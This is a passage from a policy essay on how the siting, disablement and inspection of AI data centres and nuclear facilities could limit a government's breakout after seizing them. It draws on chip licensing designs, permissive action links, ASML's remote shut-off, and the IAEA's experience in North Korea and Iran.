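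A deposit of this kind would have to include nearly all of a country's chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts American computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s. The count covers only AI supercomputers, so the true total is higher. If the United States sent 90 per cent of the counted chips abroad, the 108,000 left at home could still finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about four weeks. For that run to take a year, the United States could keep only about 8,000 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the total. Moving the rest would mean rebuilding most of the country's AI industry abroad.

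The third country would then be the host, and could seize the chips itself. It would have to be strong enough to refuse a great power that wanted its chips back, but not want to use them itself. Singapore, for example, is rich and well governed, but American warships regularly use its naval base, so China would have reason to doubt that its government would dare to destroy American property worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Destroying the chips would be easier for such a host than guarding them for years, and would give nobody a new AI capability. A threat to destroy them is most credible if the host can do it within hours, before the owner's government can apply pressure.

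### Siting in plans for a joint AI project

Some researchers propose that several governments build advanced AI together, which raises the old question of where to put the machines. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, answers it in unusual detail in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international consortium that ran the first commercial communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

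Forethought proposes putting half the project's data centres in the United States and half in the other founding countries. It chose the American half partly because Washington would refuse a smaller share and partly because electricity is cheaper in the United States. The danger it identifies is that the United States defects and takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

This siting protects much better against a seizure by one of the smaller founders than against one by the United States. If the other eight split their half equally, each would host about 6 per cent of the chips. If Germany seized its share, the United States would still have eight times as many chips, so Germany would have little to gain. If the United States seized its share, no single partner could come close to matching it. All eight together would have as many chips, but they would have to agree first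 and then train a model across eight countries, which is slower than training it at one large site.

Siting alone would therefore not restrain the United States, so the proposal adds shared off-switches and split model weights. If technically feasible, each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require six founders to agree. A government that seized a data centre would need the agreement of five other founders, or a way to copy the weights while the data centre was using them. In the model's terms, splitting the weights lengthens A's breakout time, because A may have to train a new AI model instead of running the one it has seized.

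Countries outside the project would have no such protection. Forethought wants the project to be well ahead of everyone else, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead. China could join, but not as a founder. Non-members that stop training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access, a share of the equity and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. If the United States took over the project, only that promise would protect them.

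Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized powers pool their computing power and build frontier models. They want the partnership to rely as little as possible on computing power that is foreign-owned or located in non-member states. Their aim is independence from the United States and China, but a third group with its own data centres would also increase the number of governments able to respond to a seizure. The group would start far behind, since by their figures for October 2025 the United States had nearly five times China's computing power and almost fourteen times that of the rest of the G7. Five planned European "gigafactories", with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, would together equal less than half of the American total for 2025 if their chips were no faster than H100s.

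MIRI's draft would do little to close this gap. It would bar transfers of chip-making equipment unless the Executive Council approved them by consensus, after weighing the risk that the recipient might divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. This rule would keep new hosts from acquiring the means of breakout, but it would also leave the existing leaders with most of the world's capacity.

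### A lead that compounds

Having nuclear weapons does not help a state make more of them. In the long-breakout case above, A stays two weapons ahead forever, but this lead matters less each month as both stocks grow. AI systems, however, may help researchers design better AI systems, so a state that starts earlier may also improve faster. If each side's algorithms improve by a factor of g every year and A is L years ahead, A's algorithms remain better than B's by a factor of g^L.

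The table compares two rates. The lower is a threefold yearly fall in required compute, cited by Scher and colleagues. The higher is a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year, which Forethought mentions as a possibility during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly speed up their own development.

| Yearly improvement | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
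| 3-fold | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 100,000-fold | 2.6 times | 18 times | 316 times |

At the lower rate, a balance of data centres could work about as well as a balance of reactors, because a government that took three months to respond would be only 30 per cent behind. At the higher rate, the same delay would leave it behind by a factor of 18 with equal chips. A might also use its better systems to break into B's data centres and keep B from catching up.

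Nobody knows whether progress could continue at close to the higher rate. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a state confined to one seized site might not have enough, and the easiest improvements might come first. B would then catch up once A slowed down. But a single discovery can put one state ahead even if both start equal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. If A found something similar after a seizure and kept it secret, B's equal data centre would not make up for it.

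For strategic balance to work with AI, the other hosts would need comparable chips, engineers able to use them and a copy of a model about as good as A's. Their governments would have to act within weeks, so they would need to agree in advance on what counts as a seizure. AI progress would also have to be slow enough that A could not gain a decisive lead in those weeks.

For this distribution to work, the danger would also have to come from falling behind. This was true of the atomic bomb, which threatened countries that could not retaliate with their own. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. If they are right, a second government that responded to a seizure by starting its own training run would only add to the danger.

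## Making a seized installation unusable

Disablement means making equipment unusable when its owners lose control of it. It adds to breakout time the months or years the host needs to repair the machines or learn to build its own. If the seized machines stopped working, other hosts would also have less reason to respond to the seizure by occupying their own plants. Some forms of disablement work without a decision by any foreign government.

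There are four broad methods, and they leave the host with very different things.

| Method | What sets it off | Who decides | What the host still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding fuel, parts or updates | The supplier stops deliveries | The supplier and its government | A working plant until stocks run out |
| Sealed technology | Foreign staff leave | The owner of the design | Machines it can run but not copy or repair |
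| Code or licence | Nothing, or the licence expires | Whoever holds the codes | Intact equipment and time to work on it |
| Built-in or remote disablement | Tampering, stoppage or a command | The designer beforehand, or an operator on the day | Wrecked or idle machines, stocks and know-how |

### Spare parts and sealed machines

Iran's air force shows how long a buyer can keep equipment working without its supplier. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to the Shah in the 1970s and cut off spare parts after the 1979 revolution. Iran flew the aircraft through its eight-year war with Iraq and kept some of them in service for decades with parts that were smuggled, made in Iran or taken from grounded aircraft. The embargo reduced the number that could fly, but slowly, and a government that has seized a plant to make its first bomb may need to run it for only weeks.

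Withholding fuel works even less well when the host has seized a reactor. A power reactor typically runs for a year or more between refuellings, and a government that wants plutonium can get it from the fuel already inside. Denaturing, the 1946 plan to spoil the fuel itself, failed for plutonium. Another supplier may also step in, as France did in 1982 after the United States stopped fuelling India's Tarapur reactors. Withholding updates from a data centre is less effective still, because its chips keep running on the software they already have.

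Sealing the technology is a longer-term measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thinking Big on Uranium and Iran* suggests that industrial countries buy all the world's enrichment capacity and put it under international control. International staff would run the plants, but only the few countries that had perfected centrifuges would know how to build them. France's enrichment plant at Tricastin already gets its centrifuges on "black box" terms, which let the operator run the machines but not open them.

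A host that seizes a sealed plant can use it, although it cannot easily build another. Modern centrifuges run for years without repair, so the departure of the foreign engineers would hardly matter in the first weeks. People who know the designs can also leak them. Abdul Qadeer Khan took Urenco's designs to Pakistan and, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, sent Iran incomplete designs and components in the late 1980s and more complete ones in the mid-1990s. Iran's first centrifuges were therefore based on a Dutch machine that its makers had tried to keep secret.

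### The locks on American bombs in Europe

In the late 1950s the United States began stationing nuclear bombs in NATO countries for allied aircraft to carry in a war. Until then, American soldiers were supposed to keep custody of the bombs. Late in 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases and came home doubting that the Americans really had custody. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, recalled German aircraft standing ready with American bombs attached, guarded by one American sentry with a rifle. The host government, or a few of its officers, could have taken the bombs in minutes.

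In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for the nuclear weapons in Europe. A PAL is a lock inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code, which the soldiers at the base receive only after the President has authorised the weapon's use. The weapon is locked from the day it arrives, so nobody has to activate the PAL during a seizure, and a host cannot defeat it by surprising the guards or cutting their telephone lines. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Some also let the guards destroy the weapon's essential parts, without a nuclear explosion, if attackers are about to overrun them. A guard force that can hold the gate for an hour is then useful because it gives them time to do this.

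After a seizure, the host would have a bomb it could not set off, but it would also have the plutonium or enriched uranium inside. A government with a weapons laboratory could eventually use that material. Stealing the bomb takes minutes, but because of the lock, getting a usable weapon takes much longer, which gives the United States time to get the bomb back or destroy it.

American commanders disliked the locks because they feared that a code might not arrive in a war. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some tactical weapons still had no PAL. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the Strategic Air Command had for years set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the military itself had made these locks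 ineffective.

No host state has tested the locks. The closest case was in July 2016, when the Turkish authorities cut commercial power to Incirlik air base after a failed coup and arrested its Turkish commander. The United States reportedly kept about fifty nuclear bombs there. The base ran on generators for about a week, and nobody tried to take the bombs.

Ukraine's case is closer to a seizure. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil, while Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine also had some of the factories that had built the missiles and their control systems. Western estimates of how long Ukraine would need to gain control of the weapons ranged from months to more than a year. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads, and the last ones left in 1996, so the estimates were never tested. But few analysts thought that codes alone would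 permanently prevent a capable government from gaining control of the weapons.

### An enrichment plant that wrecks itself

In *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (2006), Sir John Thomson, a former British ambassador to the UN, and Geoffrey Forden, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a jointly owned enrichment plant on Iranian soil. Western technicians would help run it around the clock, and Iran would pledge not to enrich uranium anywhere else. Thomson and Forden meant these arrangements mainly to prevent diversion.

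One of their newspaper articles, quoted in *Centrifuges & Limited Enrichment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), proposes a holding company whose shareholders would be Iran, Britain, Germany, France and possibly Russia. The company would lease Iran's enrichment facilities at Natanz, lease the latest centrifuges from Urenco, and own the fuel it produced. Jeffrey Lewis, the arms-control scholar who runs the blog, thought the main problem was that Iran could nationalise the plant, throw out the inspectors and start making highly enriched uranium. He considered such a brazen act unlikely but worth taking seriously.

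In an open letter answering this objection, Thomson argued that the presence of foreign staff would make expropriation harder and that Iran would struggle to reverse-engineer "black-box" technology, according to a summary by Paul Ingram. Lewis's *Best Option in a Bad Situation* (2006) describes a version of the plan in which the partners would run Iran's own P-1 centrifuges until the first Urenco machines came into operation, with only Iranians handling the P-1s' sensitive parts. This restriction would protect Iran's secrets from its partners and was unrelated to the risk of seizure.

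Forden and Thomson's provision against a seizure was "built-in self-destructive mechanisms". Lewis called the idea too clever by half and asked for an example of any large industrial plant that had them. A month later, in *Forden and Thomson in JIR* (Lewis, 2006), he quoted a fuller explanation from them. Operators normally leave centrifuges spinning, and Forden and Thomson expected that Iran would have to stop them to convert the plant to producing bomb-grade uranium. They wrote that it "might be possible" to design each machine to wreck itself when stopped, and suggested that Iran would then need a development programme lasting many years before it could use the machines. Nobody would have to order the destruction, so a divided board or a cut telephone line would not prevent it. Lewis came to accept one part of the argument, that Iran would find advanced machines harder to repair than its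 own.

The mechanism would have to destroy almost all the centrifuges the first time anyone used it. The plan called for a plant of five million separative work units a year and, in its later form, about 50,000 centrifuges, or 100 units a year for each machine. Making a significant quantity of bomb-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, which the whole plant could supply in nine and a half hours under ideal conditions. If 1 per cent of the machines survived, the remaining 500 would need 39 days, or about ten days if they started from reactor fuel. To limit the host to one significant quantity a year from natural uranium, the mechanism could leave no more than 54 of the 50,000 machines working. So few machines would be hard to arrange into an efficient plant, which gives some margin, but not much.

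It would also protect only against the misuse its designers had foreseen. Because it responds to a stoppage and not to a seizure, a long enough power failure could destroy the plant. The plant was never built, but in April 2021 a blackout at Natanz, which Iran blamed on Israeli sabotage, damaged a large number of ordinary centrifuges. With self-wrecking machines, an enemy that could cut the power might have destroyed the rest, at the expense of the European shareholders as well as Iran.

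The proposed plant, with a capacity of five million separative work units a year, could have fuelled about fifty large reactors, when Iran had only one under construction. A smaller plant would have been much less dangerous if seized, because a host with a tenth of the capacity would need ten times as long to enrich the same amount of uranium.

### The chipmaking machines in Taiwan

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely shut off its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded, which partly answers Lewis's question about a real industrial plant. *Chip wars* (2024), from The Next Web, says in its headline that the company could "brick" them. The machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and cost more than €200 million each. The largest customer is the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

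The Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* gives the fullest account. Unnamed sources said that ASML had reassured the Dutch government about its ability to disable the machines, and that the Dutch had run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reports that both TSMC and ASML can disable equipment. Neither article establishes who would give the order or how quickly, and nobody has publicly demonstrated the switch.

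ASML also controls the supply of spare parts for the machines, which may matter more than the shut-off command. The machines need such frequent upkeep that they soon stop without those parts, according to the Bangkok Post. An occupier who managed to block the command would therefore gain only a short period of production. TSMC's own staff do some of the routine maintenance, so an occupier would try to keep them at work, but they could not make the parts. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already told CNN that an invasion would leave the factory "non-operable".

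The occupier would still have TSMC's older machines, its finished chips and perhaps many of its engineers. These could be quite valuable. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone meant to rival the iPhone, and the phone's chip was made on older ASML equipment.

Taiwan's government has reason to tolerate a foreign switch because an invader, not the government, is expected to seize the factories. The switch may even help deter an invasion. A government that wants to keep the option of seizing a plant itself would have much less reason to tolerate such a switch.

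### Licences for AI chips

Several designs would give AI chips something like a PAL by making them depend on licences. Each licence is a short message with a digital signature, which the chip checks against a key fixed in its circuits. Only the holder of a matching secret key can produce a valid signature. A licence allows a certain amount of computing, and when the allowance runs out the chip stops or slows down until a new licence arrives. This suits a seizure better than a shut-off command, because the host can block a command by cutting the cables, but cutting them also keeps out the next licence.

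Samar Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, reviews the designs in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One design, by the researcher James Petrie, would spread thousands of small locks across each chip, with each lock controlling circuitry the chip needs to work. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be barely enough for each lock once engineers add protection against physical attack.

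RAND researchers describe an alternative in which a chip without a valid licence would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A seized data centre with 100,000 H100s would then need almost eight years for a training run of 10^26 operations that would otherwise take a month. But the slowed chips would still provide as much computing power as about 1,000 at full speed, and a host that had copied the weights of a dangerous model could run it with far less computing power than that.

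The length of the licence matters as much as the lock, because a host that seizes the data centre just after a renewal can use the whole allowance. The table is based on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and an illustrative accidental failure rate of one renewal in a thousand.

| Licence length | Operations the host can complete | Average time between accidental stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 9 × 10^23 | 8 months |
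| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10^25 | 19 years |
| 30 days | 10^26 | 82 years |

Only the six-hour licence would keep the host below the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement. With a monthly licence, the host could finish a run a hundred times larger than the limit before the licence expired. Governments would have to choose between a licence that expires too late to prevent such a run and one so short that it regularly shuts down honest operators.

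Tamper response protects the licensing system from a host that tries to open the equipment. In the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) design, a second processor sits with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and controls what goes in and out. If sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses. Soldiers who occupied the building without opening the equipment would not trigger this response, so it works against a seizure only in combination with an expiring licence.

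Ansari also covers remote disablement, in which the licensing authority withholds renewals from chips that have been diverted. One version locks a chip that cannot prove where it is. The chip exchanges messages with servers at known places, and the delay sets a limit on how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light. This is useful against smugglers, but a seized data centre has not moved, so its chips would pass the test unless the people running the servers refused to answer or the host cut the connection.

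### Several states with a key each

If one government issued every licence, it could seize the data centres on its territory and keep renewing their licences. The United States is the most difficult case because Nvidia is an American company, so a US government that seized the data centres could also order Nvidia to hand over the signing key. A lock can restrain the United States only if it requires at least one key that the US government cannot obtain.

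Some designs therefore make a licence valid only if all the participating governments, or a majority of them, have signed it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a favourable scenario in which the signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. But the paper assumes that states lack this power, which leaves reputation as the main reason for a great power to comply.

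Suppose five governments hold the keys for signing chip licences. If all five must sign, a host that seizes its data centres cannot renew a licence without the other four, but one unfriendly government can also stop everybody's chips over a trade dispute. If three signatures are enough, a single government can neither block the rest nor license itself. However, two allies could sign licences for a government that has seized its data centres, and three governments could cut off the other two by refusing to sign.

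Under unanimity, a government that seized its chips could also retaliate by refusing to sign anyone else's licences. Every data centre in the system would stop when its licence expired, and the seizing government would be the only one openly trying to break the locks. Those who think superintelligence would kill everyone might accept a general halt as the safest result, but a government that mainly fears falling behind would be tempted to break the locks on its own chips too.

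### What exists and what is still theory

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four grades of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D (plausible, but without a working prototype) and speculative. He rates hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as requiring R&D. He rates remote disablement as requiring R&D technically and speculative politically. Control by several key-holders is entirely speculative, because it has no prototype and nobody has settled who the signatories would be, how to manage the keys or what happens when one signatory does not reply.

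Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. The H100 has keys fused into it at the factory, starts only with signed software and can prove to a distant computer what it is running. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Cloud companies suspend customers' accounts every day. Ansari rates account suspension as deployable now, but it works only while the company controls the building. His ratings rest on published work and his own judgement, so a chipmaker or an intelligence agency may be further along than he knows.

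The time needed is also in dispute. Scher and Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If the work had begun when he published, in April 2026, widespread use would come between late 2031 and 2034. He fears that chipmaking and training methods will spread too far for anyone to impose the locks, by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or about 2036 on an optimistic one.

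Plans for AI treaties rely on these devices more than their readiness justifies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which four include kill switches and three include licences enforced by the chip's firmware, its built-in software.

### Whether a host would accept the switch

A government that buys locked chips gives a foreign party power over its hospitals, banks and armed forces as well as its AI laboratories, since all of them may come to depend on the same data centres. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. Governments with another supplier can buy elsewhere, and China is building up its own suppliers.

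Ansari considers the political objection to remote disablement more serious than the technical one. The IAEA has never been able to switch off a member's reactor, so an AI agency with that power would go well beyond the nuclear model. He also cites other researchers' warning that corrupt or oppressive officials could use such tools for their own purposes. A key-holder could win a concession just by hinting that the next renewal may be late. He therefore wants several jurisdictions to share the authority, though nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

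Rival powers would also have to trust the lock. China and the United States would each suspect a hidden switch in the other's design, and both would worry about what a factory might add. The FlexHEG designers recommend open-source components that anyone can examine. Examining the drawings does not prove that the finished chips match them, so inspectors would have to test samples as well.

Disabling a data centre by mistake would be expensive. The Carnegie estimate of $10 billion for the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre comes to about $2.7 million a day if that life is ten years. A licence that fails to arrive would cost the operator that much each day until somebody fixes the fault. A false alarm that blows the fuses in a data centre with 100,000 H100s would destroy about $3 billion worth of chips, at the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16. Designers will therefore be tempted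 to make the permanent mechanisms slow to act, even though they need to act quickly in a seizure.

### What a determined host can do with time

Existing chip security protects a cloud company's customers from one another. It depends on the owner of the building being honest, and RAND's researchers found that it does not protect the chip from physical attack. A host that has seized a data centre owns the building, employs engineers and no longer has to hide what it is doing.

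Ansari argues that the locks need not be perfect. Commercial firms will comply if breaking a lock costs more than a licence. A state could defeat the locks on individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but he finds it implausible that a state would do this to thousands of chips. For states, he recommends the standard the IAEA applies to its seals, which requires tampering to leave evidence inspectors can find later.

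That standard suits diversion, but after an open seizure the evidence is useless. The lock has to physically hold long enough for other states to respond. Ansari's point about scale helps only if each chip has to be unlocked separately, since a host would need about 8,000 working H100s to complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year. If all the chips shared a flaw, the host could use it to unlock the whole data centre at once. A government could also look for such a flaw in legally bought chips years before a seizure.

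Millions of chips have no such lock. A host would need 8,000 chips for its year-long run, about 0.04 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite worldwide. Older chips lack even the built-in security of the H100. External devices might monitor them, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether that would work in every case. Adding a sealed enclosure to each chip would require the owners' co-operation while relations were still good. Otherwise the unlocked chips would remain a danger until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

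As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting power to the whole facility, which they consider reliable because one operator can do it from one point. They assess only technical feasibility, and they are right if the facility's operator cheats while the government upholds the agreement. But a government that has seized the building controls the switch and the power station, and can turn the electricity back on.

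## Inspection before and after a seizure

A host can reverse a shutdown, so other states may have only the host's breakout time to act. How well they use that time depends partly on what they know when it starts.

Other governments can detect a military seizure of a reactor without inspectors, but a government that already runs the plant can seize it just by cutting the seals and expelling the inspectors. The inspectors can then tell other governments when breakout time began and what the plant held at that point. A host with a stock of reactor fuel can make a significant quantity three to four times as fast as one that starts from natural uranium, so governments that know the stock can tell how long they have to respond.

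Inspectors may also notice a takeover before it is complete. A government preparing a seizure might refuse visas to experienced inspectors, take down cameras or replace foreign engineers with its own officials. Suppose that other states need sixty days to respond and the host needs twenty to break out after the seizure. If inspectors report the preparations six weeks before the seizure, the other states have 62 days, which is just enough if they start at once. They may delay, however, because each of these preparations can have an innocent explanation.

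### How quickly the IAEA aims to notice

The IAEA sets goals for how soon its inspectors should detect the removal of a significant quantity of material. The 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary bases these goals on conversion times, estimates of how long a government would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
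| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the host has already built and tested its secret workshops and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

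Most of the goals match the slow end of these estimates. A host that removed plutonium metal could have the bomb parts ready in ten days, and the IAEA could discover the loss almost three weeks later and still meet its goal. The gap can be wider for low-enriched uranium reactor fuel. Under ideal conditions, a large enrichment plant could turn it into a significant quantity of bomb-grade uranium within a day, but the detection goal is a year. Inspectors visit large enrichment plants much more often than that. The glossary also allows longer detection times in states where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material, so a host that has behaved well for years may face fewer checks when it begins to prepare a seizure.

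These goals apply to secret diversion. If the host cuts the seals in front of the inspectors, they know at once, but they still have to persuade others that it matters. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary lists broken seals and denied access as anomalies, meaning conditions that might or might not result from diversion. According to the glossary, inspectors find out whether an anomaly in the seals or cameras means that material is missing by checking the material itself. They cannot do that if the host keeps them out.

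### North Korea, December 2002

IAEA inspectors had been at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex continuously since 1994, checking that its plutonium programme stayed frozen under that year's agreement with the United States. The IAEA's report to its governing board, *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002), describes almost day by day how the monitoring ended.

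On 12 December 2002 North Korea wrote to the IAEA that it would lift its nuclear freeze, and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. ElBaradei, the agency's head, urged it to leave them in place. By 21 December the North Koreans had cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day they cut all the seals and disabled the cameras at the pond that held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods. On 23 and 24 December they moved on to the fuel factory and the reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. On 27 December they told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to leave on the 31st. According to the IAEA, the inspectors took the cut metal seals with them.

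The detection goal for spent fuel was three months, but the agency knew about the rods the same day. It also knew roughly how much plutonium they contained, since most estimates put it at 25 to 30 kg, or three to four significant quantities. North Korea later said it had finished separating the plutonium by the end of June 2003. In January 2004 Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, visited Yongbyon and found the pond empty. If the North Korean account is right, other states had about six months to stop the work and did not. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

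The inspectors gave almost exactly the warning that the 1946 consultants had wanted, but its legal meaning was disputed. North Korea maintained that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States and did not concern the IAEA. ElBaradei answered that North Korea's safeguards agreement under the NPT required seals and cameras whether or not the freeze continued.

### Iran since 2021

Iran reduced the inspectors' access gradually. In February 2021 it stopped allowing the extra monitoring it had accepted under its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. It left the cameras in its centrifuge workshops running but kept the recordings. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. In September 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to Iran. This was hard to call a breach, because Iran's safeguards agreement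 allowed it to reject individual inspectors. Throughout, inspectors still visited Iran's declared enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, so other governments could follow the growth of the stock.

That ended in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The agency's last estimate was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* notes that this estimate rests on information from June 2025 and does not describe the present stock. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. By the formula for separative work, enriching enough of it to 90 per cent for one significant quantity takes roughly 60 separative work units, about 1 per cent of the work needed from natural uranium. A hidden plant with a capacity of only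 1,000 units a year could do that in about three weeks under ideal conditions.

The day before the June 2025 war began, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA has never inspected the plant or verified its exact location, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). The agency does not know whether it contains any nuclear material.

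A second war began on 28 February 2026. In a confidential report that June, the agency said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in Iran, according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). After the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported on 24 June that Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, expected inspections to go ahead. But by November, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power reactor, in September. In Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but says it cannot rule out diversion by Iran.

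The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of uranium enriched to 60 per cent within one month, but by November 2026 it had not verified Iran's stock for seventeen months. Much of the stock may still lie under the bombed sites. Inspectors at Yongbyon could name the day breakout time began, but if Iran has moved some of its uranium, nobody outside the country can say when it began there.

### Why lost knowledge is hard to restore

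IAEA inspectors measure a container once, seal it, and on later visits check that the seal is unbroken rather than measuring everything again. Passive seals only show whether somebody has opened them, while active ones contain a battery-powered circuit that logs each opening. Cameras cover the places where staff have to move things. As long as the record from the seals and cameras has no gaps, the IAEA has what it calls continuity of knowledge, and a measurement from years ago is still good evidence of what is in the container today.

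When somebody breaks a seal or switches off a camera, inspectors have to measure the material again, which works well if it is all still there. In December 2002 the IAEA said it needed to restore its seals and cameras at Yongbyon and measure the material. Inspectors did not return until 2007, and by North Korea's account it had reprocessed the fuel rods four years earlier. The inspectors could confirm from the empty pond that the rods were gone, but they could not tell from it where the plutonium was.

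The record is even harder to rebuild at an enrichment plant. Inspectors can compare the uranium that went in with the product and tails that came out, but the declared accounts would still balance if the host state had fed in undeclared uranium and taken away both the product and the tails. Measurements at a declared plant also would not show how many extra centrifuges Iran has built since 2021, because it can make them in small workshops.

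What a host does with a data centre during a gap in monitoring might leave no physical evidence. Inspectors who returned after a month could find all 100,000 H100s in their racks and working, even if the host had used them to complete a training run of 10^26 operations and copied the model to another site. The data centre's logs might show what the chips had been doing, but the host would have had a month to alter them.

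### Why an honest host may refuse inspectors

A host may shut inspectors out because it is breaking the rules, or because it fears what other governments will do with the information. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this fear has prevented most arms-control agreements. Access thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show the rival how to attack. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns where its gates and power lines are.

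Their model has a state A that monitors and a state B that may arm in secret. In each period B can pay a cost k for a chance λ of becoming armed. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. A can reward B for complying, but with no more than S, the total that the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. With future gains discounted by a factor δ, A can offer enough to keep B honest only if

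δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where G is the difference for B between being newly armed and being caught. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Take δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 1, G = 100 and S = 20, chosen for illustration. The condition then holds if A detects at least 39 per cent of failed attempts. If A's spies and satellites would catch only 20 per cent, the two states need inspectors.

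But inspectors' findings can also make an attack more valuable to A. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 60 to A and attacking is worth 50. If the findings raise the value of an attack to 65, A does better by breaking the agreement, so B foresees this and refuses to let the inspectors in. No agreement is possible if every level of access that would catch B's cheating also makes an attack worthwhile for A.

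Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after 1991. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. This fear had some basis, since American officials acknowledged to reporters in January 1999 that American spies had worked under cover on the UN inspection teams. But Iraq had also hidden its crash programme for years, so other governments had good reason to take its obstruction as a sign of guilt, and this belief contributed to the invasion of 2003.

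The trade-off is milder when states can check a limit without entering each other's territory. According to Coe and Vaynman, the most successful arms limits between the world wars covered only large warships, which rivals could count through espionage. Britain resisted the inspections that broader limits would have required, fearing they would reveal its military weaknesses.

Iran now makes much the same argument as Iraq. Outlook India reports that Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not move forward while the United States was publicly threatening further attacks. A visit to the Isfahan plant would show where the plant is and whether it holds uranium, and an attacker would want to know both. But refusing the visit leaves Israel and the United States to assume the worst, which may also lead to an attack.

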